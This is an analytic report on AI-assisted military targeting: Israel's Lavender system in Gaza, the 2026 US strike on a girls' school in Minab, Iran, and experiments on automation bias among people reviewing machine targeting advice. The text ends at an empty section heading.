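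Commanders wanted a faster process. In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) recounts an Israeli newspaper's report of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff said the air force had struck 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000. The army did not have that many approved targets. By 10 November 2023, the army said it had attacked 15,000. These totals include buildings, so they do not measure Lavender's contribution, but they make B.'s account of superiors shouting for more targets more credible.

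The Post also found that senior commanders reading daily intelligence reports could not tell whether a recommended target came from an algorithm or from human sources. Analysts could open the underlying information with a double click, but the commanders, who had the authority to ask for more evidence, did not know which targets most needed it.

The film *Naza*, released in September 2026, added more testimony. Named after the army's acronym for collateral damage, it draws on 24 anonymous Israeli military and intelligence personnel and on earlier reporting, according to Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026). Abraham directed it with Rachel Szor, and in Abraham and Szor (2026), *‘NAZA’*, they present the film as evidence that the killing of civilians was calculated and intentional. Having four times as many witnesses makes it less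 likely that a few disgruntled officers misrepresented the system, but the same journalist published their accounts, so the Post's reporting remains the better corroboration. The military updated its statement five weeks after the film appeared but did not withdraw its denial.

### Why membership is harder to verify than an object

An analyst can check whether a lorry is a missile launcher by looking for the launch tube, but there is no comparable feature to look for in members of an armed group who wear civilian clothes and live at home. Wolf distinguishes the facts that make someone a lawful target, such as carrying munitions for an armed group, from proxy features that only tend to accompany those facts. A uniform is a very good proxy where armies enforce its use, but changing phones every few months is a poor one, particularly in a war, when people lose phones, lend them and flee their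 homes.

Many weak proxies can add up to a strong one. In Wolf's example, a person who shows all ten of a set of features has a 90% probability of being a militant, while someone who shows nine might have a 75% or 80% probability, depending on which is missing. However, the tenth feature adds much only if the features are partly independent. A militant's brother may share his WhatsApp group, contacts and change of address just because they are brothers. Viveros Álvarez (2024), in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, warns that a system could pick out someone who merely went to the same school as a fighter.

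A reviewer who opens the file sees the same links the program found. He will often agree that they look suspicious, because engineers chose or trained the program to find links that look suspicious. He cannot see the innocent explanation, because nobody collected it. The file contains other people's messages and movements, and it may not show whether the man fights for Hamas.

Better evidence exists but takes time to get. An informant may know what the man does, an intercepted conversation may concern a military task, and a drone may film him with a weapon. The analyst still has to check where the evidence came from. If a captured Hamas file raised the man's score, finding his name in that file does not confirm the classification.

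A person's status can also change without any record of it. The Post describes soldiers obtaining real-time photographs of people in their homes and matching the faces to images of Hamas members in Lavender's database. The matches seemed accurate, but some soldiers worried that nobody had confirmed the people were still active. A face match is strong evidence of who a man is, but it doesn't show whether he has left the group since the older picture was taken.

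The army must also connect the name to a phone, the phone to a man and the man to a house. Suppose that 90% of the names are right, the tracked phone is with the right man 95% of the time, and he is still inside when the bomb falls 90% of the time. If these errors are independent, only 77% of strikes hit a militant the army meant to hit. The reported sample covered only the first of these figures. +972 Magazine reports that the army struck houses several times when the target was not inside, because officers had not checked in real time. A soldier told the Post that without AI the army might have phoned people to see whether they were at home, which would have been slower but more accurate.

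The army may never discover its mistakes. When a bomb hits a real missile launcher, the missiles may explode or the wreck may be visible from the air, but a ruined house looks the same whether the dead man was a fighter or a policeman with a fighter's old phone. If analysts record him as a militant because he was on the list, the list will seem more accurate than it was, and any later version trained on those records will learn the same mistake.

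## An outdated record and the school strike in Minab

The use of a building is easier to check than a man's membership of an armed group, because the building stays in place and satellites photograph it repeatedly. American intelligence had years of such pictures of Shajareh Tayyebeh, a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, at least one American cruise missile hit the school. It stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. The school building had once been part of the base, and American target records still listed it as military.

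The Pentagon has investigated the strike but published no findings, so most accounts of the cause come from unnamed officials who spoke to reporters.

### The strike

The school was already sending pupils home when the missiles hit. According to the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, bombs began falling on Tehran around 9:40 a.m., and staff called parents to collect their children when they heard the news. At 10:15, state media announced that schools across the country were closing. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the provincial governor put the strike at about 10:45. An article in Just Security, an American law and policy journal, estimates that between 170 and 264 pupils were still at the school.

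The missiles seem to have hit what their planners aimed at. In an analysis reprinted by TribLive, The New York Times ordered new satellite images and found precise hits on the school and at least six IRGC buildings. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, called all of the hits "picture perfect". Such precision suggests that somebody mistakenly chose the school as an aim point, rather than that a missile went astray. Polskie Radio reported that Bryant thought misidentification was the most likely explanation.

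Iran's foreign ministry called the strike deliberate and said the attackers wanted to tie up Iranian forces in rescue work, according to Michigan Public (2026). A deliberate attack would have been just as precise as a mistaken one, so the impact points cannot settle the question. The later reports about an outdated target record make it much more likely that the strike was a mistake.

President Donald Trump told reporters that he did not think the United States was responsible. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads American operations in the Middle East as head of US Central Command (Centcom), conceded in May that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026). Israel says it neither carried out nor vetted the strike, Newser reported.

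Counts of the dead run from 156 to 182. Airwars identified 157 people by name, 123 of them children, and put the total between 157 and 168, according to the Associated Press. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that the UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission on Iran also counted 157 dead, including 123 children. Shalev gives the Minab prosecutor's figure as 156. Iranian authorities told The New York Times that at least 175 people had died, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). Iranian state media reported the highest count, 168 children and 14 adults, according to Cohen's July 2026 CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. The Airwars list is the best evidence for a minimum because it names the victims. Many bodies were too badly damaged to recognise, which may explain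 part of the difference between counts.

### How a school stayed on the target list

Satellite images showed the building's new use. Washington Post reporters found a playground in the images and, by 2015, walls separating the school from the base, according to Newser. The New York Times dated the separation to 2016. CNN found an outdoor play area on Google Earth images from as early as 2017, and saw that a wall had also been built at a nearby clinic between 2022 and 2024, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. The school also had its own entrance.

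In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. That tool was not linked to the official database from which the military develops targets, so the note did not reach the commanders who later approved the strike. This account comes from a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises. An American official gave the Associated Press a similar account, saying that one analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before, but that the people who developed targets did not know.

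The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains the official database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB). The system dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. For the 2019 note to change the target's entry, somebody had to find the note, match it to the right entry, judge the evidence good enough and enter the new function by hand. If any step failed, the old entry stayed in place and looked as valid as a recently updated one.

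According to The Decoder, staff reviewed the building several more times, but nobody updated the database. The published accounts do not describe what those reviews covered. A reviewer can confirm that a building still stands at the listed coordinates, measure its roof and recommend a weapon without checking how the building is used. If the reviews were limited to such steps, repeating them would have added no protection.

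Reports differ on what the entry contained. Bloomberg's sources said that military records labelled the site an IRGC facility. According to Newser, people familiar with the operation told other reporters that the military had categorised the building as a factory, possibly confusing it with a nearby arms depot. If the second version is right, the military may have attached the wrong function to the wrong building as well as failing to update the entry. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had told checkers to look for that kind of misattribution in no-strike entries.

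The age of the images does not explain the error by itself. According to The New York Times, as cited by The Decoder, the military used images that were seven years old. Images from 2019 would already have shown the walls and the play area, which is presumably how the analyst noticed them that year. Someone had to look at the images and ask what the building was for, and old images would have been enough for that.

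The DIA has long planned to replace MIDB with a more automated system, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System, or MARS, but the change is years behind schedule. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies. When Bloomberg asked about the flaws and the delay, a DIA spokesperson did not address them directly but referred to the thorough work of the agency's analysts.

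MARS might have prevented the strike, but only if engineers had connected it to the tool that held the 2019 note. The Los Angeles Times found at least two intelligence databases that nobody had connected to the official one. Even with a connection, a person would have had to choose between the note and the old entry. The military had too few people for such work, according to Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who was Project Maven's founding director. He said targeting had withered as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the posts.

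The problem was wider than one building in Iran. In Syria in the mid-2010s, target data was sometimes 10 or 20 years old.

### Warnings that commanders bypassed

Commanders may have known the data was old. CNN reported that databases contained warnings that intelligence about potential targets in Iran was severely out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved strikes, including the one on the school. Two of Cohen's sources said they did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The Pentagon referred The New Arab's questions to Centcom, which did not reply before the outlet published *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

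This is compatible with the official's statement that target developers did not know the building was a school. A commander who sees a warning about an entry's age learns that nobody has checked it lately, but not what has changed. If the same warning covered a large share of the Iranian targets, it would not have distinguished the school from the others. Commanders would have had to recheck all those targets or leave them out of the first wave. Nobody has published how many targets carried the warning.

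The warnings still matter because vetting, the optional second look by intelligence agencies, depends on a commander suspecting an error. If CNN's account is right, commanders had reason to suspect one.

Centcom reviewed targets before the campaign, according to The Decoder, but the reporting does not establish whether that review included the optional step of vetting the Minab site. One former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting before the first day of a new campaign. Shanahan said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence.

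*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), an article for the news site Semafor, reports that former officers also described a last review, in which people check planned targets again 24 to 48 hours before a strike to confirm that they are legitimate. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If 20 reviewers had shared 1,000 targets and worked eight hours on each of the two preceding days, they would have had about 19 minutes per target, which is enough to look at a recent picture and an online map. The base was a planned target and had probably been on a list for years, so staff could have started this work before the last two days.

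The Intercept (2026) quotes a stricter account of good practice, in which staff corroborate the target with other intelligence and then examine the target and nearby civilians in "as near real time as possible". In Minab, that would have meant looking at the compound on the morning of the strike, which was a school day.

### The cuts to civilian-harm staff

The Pentagon had once employed specialists in protecting civilians. Congress directed it in late 2022 to create the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which had a director and a core staff of 30 civilian employees by April 2023, the Daily Herald reported. Such specialists help draw up no-strike lists, tell planners where many civilians are likely to be, and suggest smaller or more precise weapons, according to NPR (2026).

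Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut most of this work, about 90% of it according to former personnel who spoke to ProPublica. At Centcom, a team of ten shrank to one. ProPublica reported that the command refilled "a handful" of the posts for the Iran campaign, but an American official told NPR that Centcom had only one such staffer. The number at work on 28 February is therefore uncertain. Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that nobody from the team had reviewed the Minab site before the strike, according to *Провал разведки и технологий* (Kalinin, 2026), a Russian-language summary of Bloomberg's investigation for the Ukrainian outlet Focus.

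At 20 minutes per target, a team of ten could review 1,000 targets in a little over four working days, while one person would need about 42. That team could have reviewed the whole first day's list in the week before the war if it had dropped all other work. One specialist could have examined only a small selection, and would have needed some reason to include a supposed naval building.

But the cuts do not explain why the record was wrong. The 2019 note predates them by years, and it remained unlinked while the center was growing. To find the error, reviewers would have had to consult evidence beyond the DIA's entry. Specialists looking for civilians had more reason to check such evidence than officers looking for naval targets, so the loss of the team probably removed one of the better chances to catch the mistake. Bryant, who led the center's assessments of civilian harm and is the main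 named critic of the cuts, has criticised the Trump administration more generally. But Bloomberg's sources, who were familiar with the internal inquiry, independently mentioned the missing review.

### The dispute over AI's role

Many people blamed AI within days of the strike, because American forces were using the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software, with the language model Claude connected to it. Albergotti reported in March that this was wrong. His sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, blamed the people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs to compile target lists. They said the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, while the Minab compound would have been on a list that Centcom had compiled over decades. *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* reports that officials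 told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. They also said that Claude does not create targets directly but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers.

Bloomberg's account in September described a larger role for the software. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg's sources said that the school site was among the targets Maven recommended for attack on the first day, and that some Centcom staff had trusted its recommendations too much. Kalinin writes that some staff had expected the system to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence by itself. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data that went into the system or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that no evidence showed its software had caused the strike.

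Most of this disagreement comes from confusing who made the original error with why nobody caught it in 2026. Albergotti's sources are right that people made the error. It predates Maven, since the walls were up by 2016 and the Pentagon started the project in 2017. Bloomberg's sources were describing why nobody caught it. Staff who believed that Maven would flag a stale entry, and who saw no flag, had a reason to look no further, which is a form of automation bias.

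Palantir's reply answers the first question better than the second. Whether the staff were foolish to expect a flag depends on what Palantir and their commanders had told them the system checked, which nobody has published. Palantir also did not explain in its reply what Maven did with the age warnings that CNN described. Published reports do not establish whether the system left them out when it turned database entries into recommendations, in which case officers using it would not have seen warnings that were visible in the database, or displayed them, in which case the officers ignored them.

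It is also unproven that people working without Maven would have done better. Several earlier reviews, conducted at a peacetime pace, had failed to correct the record. But Maven had cut the time needed to draft proposed target lists from hours to minutes, according to Bloomberg. In those hours, someone might have opened the file and wondered about the playground. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely worked as programmed, but that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. One of those officials, Steven Feldstein, now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said that commanders use the systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible.

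Albergotti also argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because software can process far more information than people can and a closer look at the images would have revealed the error. Software that compares old and new images might well have detected the walls. However, his sources said that reviewers would send a target for such a comparison only if they had first noticed something odd, so they would not have sent a building that everyone took for part of a naval base. To catch this kind of error, staff would have to run the software on every planned target, including those nobody doubts.

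In October David Petraeus, a retired general and former head of Centcom, said he believed that a person had made the final decision to strike. Even if he is right, that person may have known nothing about the building except what was in the file. Centcom declined to comment on whether AI had played a part.

### The unpublished inquiry

The Pentagon's findings could resolve several of these points, but it has not released them. In March Hegseth announced a command investigation, which Just Security says is often called an "AR 15-6" after the Army regulation that governs it. A general from outside Centcom led it and submitted a first version in April, according to members of Congress. On 19 May Cooper said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In July an American official told CNN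 that the investigation was delayed because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

Lawmakers demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials intended to withhold the report until after the midterm elections of 3 November. By then it had been nearly finished for months, according to *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026). The Pentagon had not published it by 23 October, and there was no sign of a release by early December. After the Kabul drone strike of August 2021, the Defense Department took less than a month to accept responsibility and describe its operations.

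The DIA had not reviewed the strike in depth either. American forces assess the damage from a strike in three stages, and within a week analysts had completed the first two, which established that the United States was responsible. The third is a review of all the relevant images and other intelligence. Cohen's sources said nobody had ordered it by early July, which they called unprecedented for a noteworthy strike. An American official replied that the investigation was meant to replace the third stage and that the two could not run at the same time. The sources disagreed, and said Centcom had allowed only a handful of officers to see what the investigators learned from interviews. Commanders were still striking Iran at the time. Other entries in the same database may have had the same fault, and officers choosing targets from it could not learn from the Minab case.

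The UN mission's own report, published in September, concluded that American forces had acted recklessly before the strike, according to Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026). The investigators had written to Washington three times and received no reply, so they reached their conclusions without the American account of how the building became a target.

### Which checks would have caught the error

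A recent satellite image would probably have been enough, if the person looking at it had asked how people used the building. One satellite photographed the site about 15 minutes before the strike, although by then it may have been too late to stop a cruise missile. A picture from the previous week would have shown the same wall and play area. Albergotti's sources thought that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new pictures with old ones. That may be too generous, since a playground would be unusual at a naval facility or a factory.

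A Centcom damage analyst may have examined a recent image of the compound before the strike. The 2015 instruction on collateral damage limited the age of images, so the analyst would have used a recent one if the current edition has the same limit and Centcom followed it. But identifying the target was mainly other people's job, so the analyst could have measured the distance from the school to other buildings without questioning how the school itself was labeled.

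Comparing an image from before 2015 with one from 2026 would have made the change hard to miss, because the first would show one compound and the second a separate enclosure with its own entrance. An analyst who used 2019 images as the baseline could have concluded that nothing had happened, because the school's walls were already standing and the school itself may have changed very little after that. The clinic's new wall might still have caught his attention. The baseline image should date from when somebody first classified the building, but an old database entry may not record that date clearly.

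A web search would have taken the least time. Reuters reported in *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* that the school had a colourful website and years of online activity, and Reuters also found it in Iranian business listings. The search would have been an independent check, because the evidence came from people who knew the school and not from the DIA's files. An officer who thinks a building is a naval store does not know the school's name, so he has to search by location, on a public map or in local listings. He also has to match the place exactly, because more than 30 Iranian schools for families tied to the IRGC or other state institutions have the same name.

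Some targeting experts have proposed software that compares planned targets against services such as Google Maps and passes anomalies to people. In an invented example, staff look up 1,000 planned targets, five of which are really schools or clinics. They flag four of the five and wrongly flag 50 other sites. Even if staff search by hand, at five minutes per target and another 20 minutes per flagged site, the work takes about 101 hours, or one working day for 13 analysts. Only four of the 54 flags are correct, but a mistaken flag on a fixed building usually causes only a short delay. An enemy who posts a false school listing online only prompts a second look at the site.

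The no-strike list would have stopped the strike only if the school had been on it, and no published account shows whether it was. Bryant told the Associated Press that Pentagon staff knew the list was out of date when he worked there, and that work on updating it stopped under Hegseth. The 2015 instruction's rule for schools inside military bases could help only if staff knew that the building was a school. If they relied on MIDB to identify the building's function, the list would have repeated the database's mistake, and an officer who checked the target against the list would not have found it there and would have felt reassured.

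All of these checks could have been done before the war. The analyst who wrote the 2019 note had already examined the site and reached the right conclusion. For almost seven years, anyone who read the note could have corrected the target entry or asked for the school to be added to the no-strike list.

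## Experiments on people reviewing machine advice

Some Central Command staff reportedly trusted Maven too much before the Minab strike, but nobody has published how often they accepted its recommendations or how many of those were right. In an experiment, researchers can count how often people follow wrong advice because they put the errors there themselves, but the task is much simpler than a real target review.

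### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets classified aircraft in pictures as friendly or enemy by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. They practiced on five pictures with feedback, then classified ten more, with 10 or 7 seconds for each.

After answering, a cadet usually received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could keep or change the answer. The researchers randomly varied who gave the advice, whether it was right, and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still undergoing testing. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university and had done the same task in a nine-country survey in 2022.

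The main analysis covered AI advice on the easier pictures, where participants could check all three features against a guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 trials (3.9%), and civilians did so in 143 of 1,592 (9%). Those totals include trials with correct advice, in which this mistake was impossible. In a further analysis of only the trials with wrong advice, adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and trust in it, the predicted rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. These rates are roughly double the first ones because about half of the advice was wrong.

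Even the higher rates understate how persuasive the advice was, because they include trials in which the participant had already chosen the same wrong answer as the AI and so had no reason to switch. The cadets were right in 77% of practice trials. If they did as well in the timed trials, wrong advice contradicted their initial answer in about 199 of some 258 trials, and they switched in 20, or 10%. The civilians were right in only 52% of practice trials, barely better than chance, and the same calculation gives a rate of about 35% for them. These estimates are rough, but they are easier to compare with experiments that count only disagreements.

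The same way of counting makes the paper's figures for algorithm aversion unreliable. The researchers defined following advice as switching to match it, so a cadet who correctly answered "enemy", heard "enemy" from the AI and kept the answer would count as having rejected the advice. On this definition, they coded 44.4% of the cadets' trials and 45.1% of the civilians' as rejecting correct advice, and concluded that both groups refused good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice.

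Most of the trials coded as rejections of correct advice were probably ones in which the cadet's first answer was already right. If half of the 516 trials had correct advice, the researchers coded 229 of those 258, or 89%, as rejections. At the cadets' practice accuracy, about 199 of the 258 first answers would already have been right, leaving only about 30 real refusals. The experiment is therefore good evidence about automation bias but weak evidence about aversion. Kahn and colleagues also cite the USS Vincennes as a case of aversion, although its Aegis system did not identify the aircraft as an airliner.

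It is less clear why the cadets did better than the civilians. The researchers tentatively credit military education and experience with AI. Cadets scored higher on knowledge of AI and were more sceptical of it. On balance, they disagreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the civilians agreed. But within each group, neither knowledge of AI nor trust in it predicted who would follow wrong advice. The groups differed in other ways too. The cadets were volunteers, 45% of those invited, and took the test three years after the civilians, when chatbots had become common.

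### A little knowledge of AI

The civilians came from a larger experiment, which Horowitz and Kahn (2023) describe in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to rely on it too much, and people who knew a lot to come closer to relying on it the right amount.

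The results fitted that curve. People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to the algorithm's advice, those with somewhat more were biased towards it, and the bias levelled off among those with the most. The difficulty of the picture and the adviser's described competence also made a difference. The group with the most background included few real experts, since only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both of the survey's knowledge questions correctly, compared with 33 of the 236 cadets.

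If the curve also holds for individuals as they learn, a short introductory course could make reviewers more prone to automation bias than no course. The survey can't confirm this, because it compared people who already had different levels of knowledge and did not train anyone.

### A robot that disagreed at random

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues found much more deference. They gave 135 university students a simulated drone mission with 12 destinations. At each one, eight aerial photographs of buildings appeared for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a tick for enemies or a wavy line for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its mark, and the student had to say from memory which mark it had carried. A humanoid robot gave its opinion, and the student answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile.

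The robot could not process images. It agreed with the student in half the trials and disagreed in the other half, regardless of whether the student was right. Students' first answers were right 72.1% of the time. When the robot disagreed, students reversed 58.3% of their identifications, and their accuracy fell to 53.8%. They almost never changed an answer when the robot agreed, so their accuracy over the whole mission fell by about half as much, to roughly 63%.

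The robot's agreement also raised students' confidence by about 16 points on a 100-point scale when they kept their answer, although the agreement gave them no information.

In a second experiment, 423 American adults online reversed themselves more often, changing 67.3% of their identifications when the adviser disagreed. Their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, which is worse than guessing. The adviser was the same on-screen humanoid for some participants, a talking machine for others, and a machine that only displayed its answer as text for others. Participants with the text display still reversed 65.1% of the time, so the robot's human manner explains very little of the effect.

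The participants used some judgment of their own. In both experiments, those whose first answer was right were less likely to reverse it, and those who kept their first answer had been more confident in it. Participants were also less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian", which suggests that machine advice will more easily dissuade a reviewer from a strike than persuade them to make one.

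Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, but changing one's mind was reasonable given what the participants believed. Someone who remembers the right mark 72% of the time should defer to an adviser who is right more often than that, if their mistakes are independent. In the second experiment, participants rated the machine's ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. They were wrong about the machine but had no way to find out, because nobody told them after each trial who had been right. An analyst who can read only the records that produced a suspect's Lavender score is in much the same position.

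### Trainee officers and serving personnel

A 2024 Australian experiment found that neither correct nor incorrect machine advice significantly affected whether trainee officers made the right decision. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, who report it in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, showed 81 trainees video clips of about 20 seconds each, in which a stranger approached friendly soldiers. The trainees played the gunner of a remote weapon and could shoot only if they positively identified hostile intent. Some clips had no labels, and others had boxes and labels like those of a recognition model, either correct or incorrect.

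The object the stranger carried mattered far more. In one set of clips it was either a rifle or a camera. If the published estimates come from an ordinary logit model, trainees made the right decision in about 93% of the clearer clips with a rifle but only about 29% of those with a camera, so they usually shot the person holding the camera. A correct label should have helped most in the camera clips, but the researchers did not report its effect on those clips separately. With 972 decisions split among four analyses, they could have missed a moderate effect.

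In a much larger study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a close replica of a decision-support system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky (2026) writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system, especially when many civilians were at risk. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

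The researchers interpret this as algorithm aversion and report no sign of automation bias. But they compared willingness to approve strikes, and preferring human advice is a mistake only if the machine's advice is at least as good. An officer may be right to demand more from a program than from a person before approving a strike near civilians. Shereshevsky calls the work a single study with clear limitations.

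The result also seems to conflict with the 20-second approvals of Lavender's suggestions, perhaps because the army had reportedly authorised those approvals and survey participants have no superior waiting for more targets.

Research on more senior officers has mostly dealt with attitudes. Lushenko's *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about AI for strategic decisions. The officers trusted AI more when it was precise, served non-lethal purposes, left people some control and came under international oversight. Lushenko takes this as evidence against the claim that military personnel defer uncritically to machines. However, officers who sincerely favour human control in a questionnaire can still accept a wrong label at the end of a long shift.

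### Why the results differ

| Study | Participants | Could they check the advice? | What they heard about the adviser | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets, 702 young civilians | Yes, against the picture and a guide | Extensively tested, or still being tested | 8.3% and 18.2% followed wrong advice (adjusted) |
| Holbrook and colleagues | 135 students, 423 adults online | Only from memory | It could make mistakes | 58.3% and 67.3% reversed when it disagreed |
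| Dobos and colleagues | 81 trainee officers | Yes, by watching the video | Its labels could be wrong | No significant effect |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Some had more detail than others | It was a system or a human officer | Human advice won more approvals, unless there was more detail |

Holbrook's students gave way in more than half of all disagreements. Kahn's civilians were similar in age and education, yet by the rough estimate above they gave way only about a third of the time when wrong advice contradicted them. The most likely explanation is that the civilians could check the advice against the aircraft still on the screen, whereas the students had only their memory of a mark they had seen for less than a second.

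Warnings had no consistent effect. The Australian trainees were told that the labels could be wrong, and they apparently ignored the labels. Holbrook's robot also told people that it could make mistakes, but they followed its advice anyway. Reviewers who are told to be careful need other evidence to judge by, such as the video the trainees had.

Who took part also matters, because the cadets and the civilians did the same task with the same advice. But no experiment here changed only the evidence on the screen. Kahn and colleagues came close with their harder pictures, which completely hid one of the three features. They left these pictures out of the main analysis because participants could not verify the answer, although a reviewer is probably most at risk in that situation.

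### When the machine is nearly always right

The advice in the cadet experiment was wrong about half the time, and the robot's opinions were worthless. A system in real use should be much more accurate, and its users will behave differently. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. After approving 200 correct labels in a row, a reviewer has learned from experience that checking finds no errors. Instructors had also taught the Patriot crew in Kuwait to trust the system.

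Suppose a program labels 1,000 objects and gets 100 wrong. An alert reviewer catches 60 of the errors, so 40 get through. A better program gets only 10 wrong, but the reviewer has grown used to its being right and catches just two, so eight get through. The better program is still safer, but a staff that assumed its reviewers still caught 60% of errors would expect four to get through instead of eight.

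Reviewers can also make a result worse. Lushenko cites research in which people and AI together performed worse than the better of the two would have alone. Holbrook's participants would have been more accurate without the machine's advice. With a very good classifier, the danger is that a reviewer overrules correct labels.

Measuring how well people catch rare errors requires far more trials than the experiments so far have used. If a program mislabels one item in 100, a reviewer would have to examine about 1,000 labels to encounter ten errors. Kahn's cadets examined ten pictures each, and Holbrook's participants had 12 trials.

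### Changes to the review procedure

People often propose asking reviewers to judge before they see the machine's answer, because this should keep their judgement independent. Participants in both Kahn's and Holbrook's experiments judged first, but Holbrook's still reversed most of their answers when the machine disagreed. Judging first is therefore not enough by itself. It may still help, but neither experiment measured how much, because neither had a group that saw the advice first.

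Holbrook and colleagues propose requiring people to spend time thinking before the advice appears, or showing it only on request. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which similar measures reduced overtrust in a machine that helped people plan healthy meals. The result is encouraging, but planning meals is very different from deciding whether a compound is a missile store.

A force could make better use of the reviewer's first answer by recording it and getting new evidence whenever it differs from the machine's. In Holbrook's experiments, the harm came from asking the same person to reconsider without new evidence. If each disagreement had gone to someone with a new photograph, the robot's random advice would have wasted a great deal of time but would not have led anyone to abandon a correct answer. The recorded answers would also show how often the reviewer and the machine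 make the same mistakes. The method suits images better than lists of suspects, since an analyst who opens a man's file because a program proposed him has already seen the advice.

Telling reviewers how reliable the adviser is can change their behaviour, even when the description does not reflect its accuracy. Cadets switched their answers in 8.5% of trials when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when told that it was still being tested. Civilians switched at nearly the same rate in both conditions, 11.7% and 11.4%. The paper's summary statistics put overall switching at about twice these levels without explaining why, so the comparison between conditions is more reliable than the percentages themselves. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but the researchers made the advice equally accurate in both conditions, so the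 description did not help cadets judge whether it was right. The cadets still behaved sensibly, because a well-tested system should deserve more trust in real life, but a supplier who overstates its testing can expect the same response. None of these experiments varied a confidence score for each object, like the 0.87 on a detector's box, so they do not show whether reviewers would use one well.

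In *Black Box Warfare*, more detailed explanations removed the reluctance to approve the system's recommendations, and the abstract describes the resulting evaluations as more thoughtful. Approving more recommendations is an improvement only if the additional ones are correct. People might also be more likely to approve an attack on the wrong house if the system gave detailed reasons for it. To test this, researchers would have to attach explanations to both correct and incorrect recommendations and count how many of each people approve.

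Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, who found that the best designs prompt people to question the output and verify it independently. Explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI. By that standard, a list of the features that raised a score is less useful than information the reviewer can check, such as the date when a person last confirmed a building's use.

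The evidence on training is indirect. The cadets' lower rate of automation bias suggests that training may help, but people were not randomly assigned to receive it. A better test would train a randomly chosen half of a group of analysts and compare how both halves respond to right and wrong advice. If the test counted only how often analysts accepted wrong advice, a course that taught them to reject all advice would get a perfect score.

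Supervisors might address the problem of rare errors by planting labels they know to be wrong among the real ones. Reviewers would see mistakes more often, and supervisors could measure how many they catch. None of these experiments tested the idea, so its effect on target review is unknown. If a reviewer caught 15 of 20 planted errors, their true detection rate would probably be between 51% and 91%, which is imprecise but much better than an assumption. Supervisors would need a reliable way to remove every planted label before it reached a unit that could fire, and they would have to monitor whether reviewers began to reject correct labels too.

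### From the laboratory to combat

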